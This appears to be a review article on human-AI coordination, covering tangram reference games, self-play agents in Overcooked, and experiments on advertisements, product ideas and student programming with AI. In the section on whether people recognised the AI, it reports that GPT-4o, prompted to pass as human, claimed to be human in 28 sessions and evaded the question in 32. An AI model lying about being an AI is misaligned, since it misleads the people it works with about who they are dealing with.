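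Boyce and colleagues also gave the directors' messages to CLIP, a text-and-picture model of the kind tested in *TRACE*. On its own, CLIP chose correctly 31% of the time, partly because it was biased towards certain figures whatever the text said. Training a small network to reinterpret its scores raised accuracy to 55%, so the scores contained more information about which figure resembled the description than CLIP's choices showed. At least part of the apparent difference between how CLIP and people interpret the figures was therefore a bias that a modest correction could remove.

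*TRACE* gives another reason not to exaggerate the difference. Across 1,013 tangrams, CLIP did worse on the figures that people find hard to name, and this pattern was stronger in the larger of the two versions tested. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation, but we would expect the opposite trend if better models saw the figures less and less as people do.

### A shared starting vocabulary

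If the problem is that a person and a model interpret the figures differently, teaching both the same names at the start should remove most of it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test of this. People and Llama 3 70B, an open language model, learned the same invented words, such as "watopo", for items that varied in shape, colour and number. They then took turns, with one naming an item and the other picking it out from four. The model received each item's features as text, so it had no ambiguous picture to interpret.

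Human pairs improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Human-AI pairs also improved, but reached only 66%, below both human pairs and AI pairs. Human-AI pairs can therefore do worse even when the task doesn't require anyone to judge what a shape looks like.

The people had hardly learned the words, however, so the experiment isn't a clean test of a shared vocabulary. After two rounds of study, they chose the right word about half the time and could reproduce it exactly in only 10% of cases, while Llama had the full list in its prompt. Once the game began, human pairs quickly replaced most of the words they had been taught. The mixed pairs' words ended up more like those of human pairs than those of AI pairs, so Llama did adapt to its partners, but not enough to close the gap.

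Different word associations could also make it harder for people and models to agree on words when there are no pictures. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a game in which both partners type a word at the same time and keep going until they type the same one. It took 8.4 rounds on average with GPT-4o and 6.4 with another person. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when playing with GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that the model moved towards people's words more than a person would, so people left the adjusting to it. This could slow a pair down even if both partners had the same associations.

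A better experiment would use the tangrams and teach both partners the same ten names, taken from successful human pairs. The game would start only when each partner could find every figure from its name. If mixed pairs then performed as well as human pairs, they had probably done worse before because the partners didn't read the figures the same way. If they still did worse, the cause would more likely be how the partners use and change names during play. Some pairs should learn names from AI pairs instead, in case human names suit people better and give the model more to learn.

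Researchers could test whether people and GPT-5 interpret analogies differently, or whether the model is just poor at recognising tangrams, by removing the interaction. They would take analogies of equal length written by people and by GPT-5, and show them to new people and fresh copies of the model, without feedback. If each group understood its own kind's analogies better, that would indicate a difference in interpretation. Poor recognition would be the explanation if the model did badly with both kinds. Jones and colleagues could also use their existing data to report accuracy separately for turns in which the person directed and turns in which the model did.

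Even a real difference in interpretation need not be permanent. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) adjusted a small open model's vision using human descriptions of tangrams, then trained it to prefer short messages that worked. With human matchers, its success rose by 27% over a game while its messages became 29% shorter. Changing only the model was enough to help the pair, though forming a convention may take two compatible partners.

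## The view that agents trained with copies of themselves misjudge people

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5 to find out which part of its training made it a poor partner at tangrams. But the agents in research on cooperative video games are small neural networks that researchers train from scratch with whatever partners they choose. If an agent works better with people after training with different partners, its old training partners were part of the problem.

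Self-play, the usual training method, helped produce programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it works much less well when the program has to cooperate with a person.

### How self-play produces a poor partner

When two cooks carry food around a narrow, ring-shaped corridor, they can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go opposite ways.

At the start of self-play, the agent picks a direction at random. By chance, it goes clockwise slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Its partner is a copy and does the same, so going clockwise works 55% of the time and going anticlockwise works 45%. Training reinforces the direction that works more often, so both copies go clockwise more, which makes clockwise work even more often. Eventually both always go clockwise and never collide.

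By then the agent gains nothing from watching its partner, and it no longer meets anyone coming the other way. If the copy is replaced with a person who is equally likely to go in either direction, the two meet head-on half the time, and the agent has had almost no practice at getting out of the way.

If the agent's training partners had gone clockwise and counterclockwise equally often, always going clockwise would have worked only half the time. Watching the partner and going the same way would have worked nearly every time, so the agent would have learned to do that. Several remedies that researchers have tried depend on this effect of varied partners.

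Let S(*a*, *b*) be the average score when *a* plays with *b*. Self-play trains an agent *a* to maximize S(*a*, *a*). A person who plays with strategy *h* needs an agent with a high S(*a*, *h*), which a high S(*a*, *a*) does not guarantee.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why training an agent with copies of itself does less harm in competitive games. A competitive agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In their example, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 points and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for 8 points, which requires its partner's best reply. When the person does something else, the pair gets 1 point, the worst result in the game. Agents that train together can also develop private signals, as some did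 in the card game Hanabi.

### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps, and at each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with the object in front of them. The players can't talk.

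One of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, is much like the corridor above. Players have to travel between the bottom-left and top-right corners. The self-play agents usually kept to one direction for any given part of the job. They often ran into people and kept pushing until the person gave way.

In another kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for the person to collect a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

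To train an agent for human partners, the researchers collected about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They then trained small networks to predict what a person would do in a given situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. These networks can play the game as human proxies. The researchers made one proxy for training agents and another, from separate games, for testing them.

The self-play agents scored very well with their copies and far worse with the test proxy. That alone doesn't show that they misjudged their partner, because people are slower than agents and make mistakes, which would lower any agent's score. So the researchers trained another agent directly with the test proxy, to see how well a thoroughly prepared partner could do. This splits the self-play agent's loss into two parts:

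loss = (self-play agent with its copy − prepared agent with proxy) + (prepared agent with proxy − self-play agent with proxy)

The first part of the loss comes from having a weaker partner, and the second from having trained with the wrong one. The second part was substantial, but an agent trained with the other human proxy, which had to stand in for the test proxy, avoided much of it.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. People scored significantly more with the proxy-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or with agents from a small population that had trained together (p < 0.01). Scores with the proxy-trained agent were the highest of the three in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two in the remaining kitchens. In some cases, people did better with it than with another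 person.

The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because real people adapt. In a kitchen called Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People could learn to keep that route clear, but a proxy doesn't learn during a game.

The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The players knew their partner was an AI and may have been trying to see where it would fail. With those games restored, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

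The self-play agents were poor predictors of people's moves, and the human proxies were fairly good ones, when what each agent would have done in the person's position was compared with what the person actually did. This is more direct evidence that the self-play agents misjudged people in the way the theory predicts.

Training with proxies may have helped only because they acted more randomly than the self-play agents and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues tried to check this with a planning program, which works out the best joint plan again after every move and so never faces an unfamiliar situation. It still did much worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself, largely because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible. But the planner could handle only two of the kitchens, and the researchers accepted that wide enough experience might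 recover most of the loss without human data.

### A repeat of the comparison in 2026

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had human pairs and human-AI pairs play 20 games each in Cramped Room. They trained their agent through self-play, the same kind of method Carroll and colleagues used, so the study repeats the 2019 comparison rather than testing the strongest AI systems of 2026.

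Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, many more than the mixed pairs did. Mixed pairs showed no significant change over the 20 games, while human pairs improved steadily.

People in the mixed pairs gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to the agent, but the number of soups stayed about the same. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were still learning, and that this didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the task by itself. The agent had also stopped learning before the experiment began, so only the person could adjust to their partner, whereas in a human pair both people can.

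After exclusions, the study had only 23 people in mixed pairs and 18 human pairs. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and they present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive study. The gap between AI pairs and mixed pairs fits the self-play explanation. But the experiment tested only one agent, and without another trained differently, it can't show how much of the gap came from self-play and how much from people being slower.

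### Varying the training partners

The data used to train a human proxy limits how well it can imitate people. In two of the 2019 kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxies imitated people poorly, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why training agents with them helped less there. The proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in one place. Agents that trained only with a competent proxy often learned to let it do all the cooking. To prevent this, the researchers usually started training with self-play and gradually introduced the proxy.

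Another approach, fictitious co-play, uses no human data. DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced it in 2021. Researchers train several self-play agents from different random starting points, save a copy of each early, midway and late in training, and then train a new agent with all the saved copies as partners. Some partners go clockwise and some anticlockwise, and the early copies make many mistakes, so no single habit works with all of them.

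Such a collection of training partners can still lack the personal preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this and added onions, making mixed soups that were worth nothing. Its training partners had differed in skill and routes, but all had learned to maximise the same official score. Yu and colleagues instead gave the training partners hidden preferences.

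Deliberately searching for different conventions, instead of relying on random starting points, can also help. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 25 people play Coordination Ring with four agents. People averaged 3.25 when they played with a human expert, and only the agent trained on deliberately varied conventions did better (p = 0.045). In the recorded games, people followed several different conventions, so an agent that had learned one typical human style would have failed with some people.

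### Varying the kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that a single agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> different kitchens. Their agent trained only through self-play, but the kitchen kept changing, so a rule such as "always use the top pot" would fail when the pots were somewhere else. In their human study, people cooperated better with this agent than with one trained on a population of partners.

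This fits poorly with the simplest version of the self-play explanation, because the agent still trained only with itself. Self-play seems to be most harmful when the task is narrow enough for the agent to succeed with fixed habits.

Training in varied surroundings doesn't stop agents from forming every kind of private convention, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a simple game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained through self-play with many goal positions coped well when the goals moved, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. Two copies can share a rule for choosing between the goals that works wherever the goals are.

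Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They first trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved copies at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then trained with these saved copies, again across many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which depends partly on what the partner is about to do.

They tested this agent against five others with 73 people recruited online. Each person was randomly assigned to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one 200-step game with every agent, in random order. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the kitchen they were tested in. People still scored significantly more with the new agent than with any of the others. They also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely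 to get in the way.

Participants played only one short game with each agent, so the experiment measures how well people coordinate with an unfamiliar partner, not how much the pair improves with practice. It also included no human pairs for comparison.

More variety among training partners isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners behaved in the same situations, with zero meaning they all acted alike. Partners trained by Sarkar and colleagues' method scored 0.43 and those used to train the new agent scored 0.30, yet people did better with the new agent. The two methods differ in other ways too, but variety probably helps most when it covers things people do.

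### Adapting to a partner's skill

An agent that can work with many partners may still treat them all the same. To test whether their agent adapted, Zhang and colleagues paired it with AI partners from different stages of training. In one situation, the agent was holding an onion near a pot that contained one onion, while a pot further away contained two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, since the partner could be expected to fill the other. With a less skilled partner, it was more likely to walk to the further pot and get one soup cooking.

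The agent's internal state also contained a rough estimate of how skilled its partner was. When it played with people, this estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience with *Overcooked*. The difference in behaviour was measured only with AI partners, so it's less certain that people benefited from it.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, split the agent's decisions into two levels. The first selects one of five or six ways of responding, based on how the partner has been playing. The second carries out the individual moves. During training, the second level receives extra reward for making these responses clearly different from each other, because otherwise they tend to become the same.

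They compared this agent, called IAD, with an earlier two-level agent called HiPT. Thirty people signed up to play a session with each, in random order, and 24 completed both. The table gives average points per game with people and with a human proxy.

| Kitchen | HiPT with people | IAD with people | HiPT with proxy | IAD with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 93 | 149 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 66 | 124 |
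| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 78 | 97 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 35 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 25 | 35 |

People scored between 30% and 75% more with IAD, though the paper's text gives the range as 22% to 47%, which doesn't match its own figures. The paper doesn't report how much people varied around the averages, and 24 is a small group, but people scored higher on average with IAD in all five kitchens.

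The proxy also picked the better agent every time, but it predicted the actual scores poorly. It underestimated how well people would do in Asymmetric Advantages and overestimated it in Coordination Ring.

### Building in human norms and movements

Researchers can also work out the rules that make human coordination succeed and give them to the agent directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50 points. If they collide, both lose their points, and the driver is fined 100 and the pedestrian 150.

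Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful crossings from 3,456 games between 96 people. It becomes clear early who will go first. One player takes priority while the other gives way, instead of both rushing or both hesitating. The player who is closer or faster usually goes first, with some extra priority for the car, whose player has less to lose in a crash.

They wrote these rules into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They did the same with three other prompts, and 24 new people played against all four networks.

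Mixed pairs whose network followed the three rules scored 43% more in total than human pairs, and nearly four times as much as mixed pairs whose network came from a prompt that only described the game. Much of the gain over human pairs probably came from avoiding collisions. Pairs with the three-rule network scored only 12% more than pairs whose network came from a prompt that just told the model to be cautious, so pairs with the cautious network scored about 28% more than human pairs (1.43 / 1.12 ≈ 1.28).

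In games between AI agents, networks trained to copy the human games all did worse than the network with the three rules. A network trained only on the smoothest human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training games included no examples of anyone recovering from a bad start.

Two copies of an agent can also be too similar to play this game well. In the ring-shaped corridor, partners succeed by doing the same thing, but at a crossing one must go while the other waits. Copies without the rule about who has the advantage scored poorly together because they had no good way to decide which should yield.

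An earlier experiment used equations for how people move to build human behaviour into an agent. In *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), two players had to herd virtual sheep into a circle and keep them there. The sheep wandered at random and fled from any player who came close.

Most human pairs start by dividing the field, with each player chasing whichever sheep on their side has strayed furthest. Some pairs discover a better method, in which both sweep back and forth around the herd to form a kind of moving fence. The agent could use either. It selected the furthest sheep on its own side and moved towards it as if pulled by a spring:

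r″ + b r′ + k(r − r<sub>goal</sub>) = 0

Here r is the agent's distance from the centre of the circle, r<sub>goal</sub> is a point just beyond the sheep, k is the strength of the pull, and b is the damping that stops the agent from overshooting. A similar equation controlled the agent's angle around the circle. Once the sheep were close to the centre, the damping in this equation became negative, so the agent kept swinging from side to side instead of settling at one angle. Another term linked its swing to its partner's, which let the agent and its partner fall into a shared rhythm as human pairs do.

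Mixed pairs performed as well as human pairs. A review by the same research group, *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025), adds that novices did about as well with the agent as with a human expert, and that 63% of them took it for a person. So an AI partner doesn't have to make a pair perform worse, at least in a task simple enough for a few equations to describe how people move. The agent also had the better herding method from the start, which many novices never discover, so its success came from skill as well as from moving like a person.

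### Whether the agent is just doing more of the work

A pair can score higher without coordinating any better, because a fast enough agent can make most of the soup while the person stands aside. The agent in the 2026 Cramped Room study could do most of the job alone. The number of deliveries each partner makes doesn't show who did more of the work, since a person who delivers every soup may not have put any onions in the pots.

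People did better with the proxy-trained agent than with the self-play agents of 2019, even though pairs of self-play agents scored extremely well. This suggests that a good partner needs more than individual ability, but it isn't conclusive, since an agent can be excellent with a copy of itself without being much good alone.

The Forced Coordination kitchen is a better test because neither player can make and serve a soup alone. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, people scored 35 points there with IAD and 20 with HiPT. IAD could not have earned the extra points by doing the whole job itself, although it may have been quicker at its own part. Both scores are very low, at less than two soups per game.

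In other kitchens, it's not clear that the agents were doing their partners' share of the work. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone could score about 150 points in 1,200 steps in Coordination Ring and about 180 in Counter Circuit, or roughly 50 and 60 points in a normal game of 400 steps. If people in Ahmad and colleagues' study played games of that length, they scored slightly higher with IAD (60 and 63 points) than one person would have alone, and lower with HiPT (46 and 40). An agent that could do the whole job while its partner kept out of the way should have scored higher than that.

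The crossing game avoids part of the problem by scoring each player separately. People earned 68 points on average with the agent that followed the three rules, more than with any of the other three agents. The agent also earned 24% more for itself than the average player in a human pair, so both partners gained, and the agent was not simply giving way every time.

*Overcooked* researchers could test the objection directly by having each agent cook beside a partner who stands still, then beside a person. If the agent scored no higher with the person, the person would have added nothing. A higher score would show that the person helped, but two cooks can both be useful while working separately, so the researchers would also need to measure how much each cook's work depended on the other's.

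## The view that people work differently with an AI, and can gain by it

Ju and Aral argue that telling an AI what to do and leaving it much of the work is itself a sensible way to coordinate with it.

Two colleagues have to get along while they do the job, so they apologise for delays, soften criticism and talk through disagreements. An AI follows instructions without any of this, so a person can just give directions and hand over part of the task. If this is right, a person and an AI can do well together without working as two people would, as long as the person works in a way that suits the AI.

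### The advertisement experiment

Ju and Aral's results cover 2,234 people in the United States who made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Of these, 1,258 worked with GPT-4o and the rest with another person. Each pair had 40 minutes, a chat window and a shared workspace where either partner could write the text, choose a picture or generate a new one. They could submit as many advertisements as they liked. Two people would win $100, and each participant's chances depended on both the number and quality of their advertisements.

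The AI could see the chat and the current advertisement, including the picture, and every 10 seconds it could either act or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit the finished work. In human pairs, both people had to confirm each submission, while in mixed pairs the person could submit alone. This may have given mixed pairs a small advantage in speed that has nothing to do with how people treat an AI. (The AI partners also had randomly chosen personality traits, and Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, found that how these matched the person's own traits affected the quality of the advertisements.)

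### More advertisements, better text and worse pictures

People working with the AI submitted 5.8 advertisements on average. Human pairs submitted 7.6, or 3.8 per person, so those working with the AI submitted about 50% more per person.

That figure depends on how one treats human pairs that broke up. The paper's March 2025 version covered 83 more human pairs, the same number as the broken-up sessions that Ju and Aral later excluded. Its figures imply 73% more advertisements per worker in mixed pairs than in human pairs, and no significant difference per pair. The later figure better measures how two people work together when both stay, while the earlier one includes the risk that a human partner will leave.

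Another group of about 1,200 people rated the advertisements on a 7-point scale. Advertisements from mixed pairs scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for pictures. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

Some of the mixed pairs' advantage in text may come from completing more of it rather than from writing it better. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and completion rates for the headline and the other two pieces of text were 15 to 17 percentage points higher in mixed pairs than in human pairs.

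Ju and Aral suggest that the pictures were worse because GPT-4o was poor at judging what looks appealing, whereas two people could discuss pictures until they found one they both liked. AI models' ability to judge pictures may have changed since 2024.

The text from mixed pairs was also less varied. Ju and Aral used a language model to represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then measured how far each one was from the average for its group. Texts from mixed pairs were closer to their group's average. This would matter to someone who wants to try ten different approaches, though perhaps not to someone who needs one good advertisement.

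Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X for 20 days. The ads appeared about 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. The margin of error for click rate runs from about 6% lower for mixed pairs to about 4% higher, which rules out a big difference in clicks.

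Advertisements with better-rated text got more clicks. Ju and Aral calculate that the better text from mixed pairs raised the click rate of their advertisements by about 1%, or roughly one extra click for every 70,000 times an advertisement appeared. Even this small gain is uncertain, because nobody randomly varied the quality of the text, and something else about those advertisements may have attracted the clicks.

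### Directing and delegating

People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. The share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher, and the share of social or emotional messages was 11 points lower. One person asked the AI, "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?", and it did. In a human pair, someone apologised for going to get coffee, and their partner told them to take their time.

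People working with the AI also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The AI wrote 58% of it, compared with 50% for a human partner.

The second comparison is less informative than it looks, because the figure for human pairs has to be about 50%. If one person writes 70% of the text and the other writes 30%, their partners' shares are 30% and 70%, which average 50%. The average would be the same if one of them had written everything. Although the AI wrote somewhat more than half the text, this doesn't show that people delegated more to it than they would have to a willing colleague.

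Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, so they can conclude that working with this AI caused the differences in messages and edits. The lack of social upkeep is only one possible reason, because the AI differed from a human partner in other ways too. For example, it was prompted to ask for confirmation before every action and to put a question or suggestion to anyone who went quiet. People would probably send more messages about the task to any partner who behaved like that.

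In the three minutes after someone first praised the AI's work, the AI's share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the three minutes before. There was no such increase after people praised a human partner. Ju and Aral think people found out what the AI could do and then left more to it. But the prompt may also explain the increase, since an AI that has to wait for approval will naturally write more once someone approves.

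### Which kind of talk goes with better results

Ju and Aral also compared pairs of the same type. People in human pairs whose messages were more social made more advertisements, while people in human-AI pairs who kept more to the task made better-rated advertisements.

The table shows how results differed, on average, when the share of one kind of message was 10 percentage points higher. The figures for mixed pairs combine the paper's estimates for human pairs with its estimates of how mixed pairs differed.

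| Kind of message | Pair | Advertisements per person | Text rating | Picture rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the task | Human | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| About the task | Mixed | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Social or emotional | Human | +0.42 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Social or emotional | Mixed | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Nearly every message was one of the two kinds, so the bottom half of the table mostly repeats the top half with the signs reversed.

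For the number of advertisements, the pattern in human pairs is better described as disappearing in mixed pairs than as reversing. The +0.05 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.18, calculated from the published standard errors, so it could easily be zero. The ratings do change direction, but only by a few hundredths of a point on a 7-point scale.

Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone to chat or to stick to the task, so how the work was going may have affected how people talked. Pairs who are stuck have to discuss the problem, which leaves them less time to joke. The March 2025 version gives some support for this, since messages about the content of the advertisements expressed confusion or asked for clarification more often in human pairs than in mixed ones.

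Delegation doesn't explain the higher output either. Among people working with the AI, those who left more of the writing to it got better ratings for text but submitted fewer advertisements. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged. Some delegation may still have helped everyone in the mixed pairs.

### Whether people recognised the AI

GPT-4o had instructions to pretend to be human, but 94.5% of the people who worked with it and later answered whether their partner was a human or an AI recognised it as an AI. Only 57.4% of people with a human partner correctly identified their partner as human.

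Part of this difference comes from the scoring. People answered on a 7-point scale, and Ju and Aral counted the midpoint as believing the partner was an AI. Someone who chose the midpoint because they had no idea was therefore marked right if the partner was an AI and wrong if it was a person.

In 97 of the 1,258 mixed sessions, the person asked about the partner's identity or mentioned an AI system by name. The AI admitted it was an AI in 37 of these, claimed to be human in 28 and avoided the question in 32. Lying made little difference, since 96% of the people it lied to still thought it was an AI.

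Ju and Aral argue that recognising the AI strengthened the change in how people worked. Those who recognised it sent more messages, and in an analysis that used human pairs as a comparison, recognition was also associated with more talk about the task. However, only 56 people who answered the question failed to recognise the AI. Ju and Aral found no significant difference between them and the 954 who did in a direct comparison of delegation and the share of messages about the task. People who send more messages also have more chances to notice that their partner is an AI, so experiments that vary only what people are told about their partner are a better test of the claim.

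### What one person might have done alone

The 50% advantage could mean that GPT-4o helped people, that human partners held each other back, or both.

Suppose one person could make four advertisements alone in 40 minutes. The AI would then have added 1.8, and a second person 3.6. Two people would have made nearly twice as many as one, so they would have lost very little output to coordinating with each other.

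Now suppose one person could make 5.8 advertisements alone. The AI would have added nothing to that number, and the whole difference would come from people producing less when they had to work with another person. This would fit the idea that social upkeep takes a lot of effort.

Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't tell these possibilities apart because nobody in their experiment worked alone. The social upkeep explanation holds only if the figure for a person working alone is clearly above four. If it isn't, a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o writes quickly.

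### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which 791 employees spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, and met by video call.

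Experts who did not know how a solution had been produced rated its quality from 1 to 10. The table gives quality and positive emotions in standard deviations relative to people working alone without AI. The emotion figures measure how much people's enthusiasm, energy and excitement changed during the task.

| Who worked | Solutions | Quality | Rated in the top 10% | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
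| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. People with AI also did clearly better than people working alone, so the AI did more than spare them from working with a colleague. Two people did better than one, so the effort of getting along didn't cancel out the value of a second person. But everyone submitted just one solution, so the experiment can't show whether that effort slows people down.

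The AI seems to have helped partly by supplying knowledge that would otherwise come from a colleague. People from research and development who worked alone proposed more technical solutions than people from the commercial side, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Among employees who didn't usually develop new products, two people did hardly any better than one (+0.02), while one person with AI did considerably better (+0.32).

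Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly estimate how much of AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised quality by 0.37 for people working alone but by only 0.15 for pairs. If it had only improved each person's own work, it should have helped both about equally. They therefore attribute about 40% of the benefit for people working alone (0.15 / 0.37) to better individual work, and the other 60% to things a human partner would have provided. They call this split indicative, and it depends on the 0.15 improvement for pairs, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

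Human partners may have been more useful for judging ideas than for producing them. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to write up. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI, alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would have been right 20% of the time. The people using AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better. In the advertisement experiment, human pairs also did better at choosing a picture, the part that depended most on judgement.

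Many people at Procter & Gamble also delegated heavily, submitting solutions in which the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences, though others kept none of its sentences. As with the advertisements, solutions written with AI were more similar to each other than those written without it.

The effect on people's mood is harder to interpret. Participants had joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have enjoyed the day less. The company also gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company, although the researchers say they remained independent.

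### Programming with a student or with Copilot

In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) had 22 students each work on short Python programming tasks for 20 minutes with another student and for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1. The order of the partners varied, as did the order of the two sets of four tasks. A week later, each student repeated all the tasks alone.

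Each finished task earned 20 points, plus up to five more depending on how much time was left, so finishing all four just in time scored 80 and finishing with half the time left scored 90. Pairs of students averaged 74.3 points, and students with Copilot averaged 14.1 points more. The difference per worker was much larger, because each student using Copilot produced a full set of solutions, while each pair produced one set between them.

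Students also found the work easier with Copilot. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings were 23 points lower for mental demand and effort and 29 points lower for time pressure. One student said they felt pressure to keep up with a human teammate but did not fear being judged by Copilot. This is close to what Ju and Aral mean by social upkeep.

But students' mood and energy rose after working with another student and fell after working with Copilot, a difference of 1.2 points for mood and 2.1 for energy on 7-point scales. At Procter & Gamble, people's mood improved more when they used AI, but those working alone there had no human partner to compare it with, whereas each student worked with both a person and Copilot. Some students enjoyed discussing the problem with another person and felt they had contributed more, so the social side of working together had benefits as well as drawbacks.

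It is unclear whether students learned less with Copilot. A week later, they scored 4.8 points lower on tasks they had first done with it than on tasks they had first done without it, but the difference was not significant. Gardella and colleagues also report that scores fell 18.9 points more from the first session to the second on the tasks first done with Copilot, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). That figure is the sum of the 14.1 points Copilot added in the first session and the 4.8-point difference in the second, so about three-quarters of it reflects how well students did while they had Copilot rather than what they forgot.

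This experiment had no group working alone in the first session either, but an earlier study gave the same tasks to beginners, who took about 25 minutes for four tasks alone and about 10 with AI. Copilot therefore probably sped students up, and not only by sparing them the effort of working with someone else.

Copilot could solve every one of these tasks from a pasted description alone. One student recalled copying the instructions into the chat without even thinking about the task. For students who worked this way, the score mostly measures Copilot's ability, and there was very little to coordinate. Gardella and colleagues note that on messier or less clearly specified tasks, people might have to help Copilot more, and its advantage over a human partner might shrink.

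## Whether AI-AI success predicts success with people

In both matching games, people paired with an AI ended up scoring well below AI pairs, which suggests that developers can't find out from simulations alone whether a model makes a good partner for people. Simulations are much cheaper because they pair a model with a copy of itself, so developers don't have to recruit people. Results for AI pairs also differed between the two games. GPT-5 copies reached 99% accuracy with tangrams, while GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92% to 77% with baskets.

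### Two games with opposite trends

| | Baskets | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put 12 of 18 pictures in order | Find one of 10 figures |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Conversation | Free chat | One description, no reply |
| Feedback | After each round of 12 | After every description |
| Repetitions of each item | 4 | 5 |
| Model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 |
| Reasoning setting | None | Low |
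| Prompt | Detailed rules, and a written plan before each message | The students' instructions, plus formatting |

The starting points explain some of the contrast. Basket pairs began with about 11 of the 12 baskets right and could hardly improve, whereas tangram pairs began with 56% right. Tangram pairs also got feedback after every description instead of once a round, which gave them more help in learning.

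The director can lose its place only in the basket game, because the software in the tangram game marks the target each time. If the director skips the third of the 12 baskets, describes the rest one place early and returns to the skipped one at the end, ten baskets will be in the wrong position.

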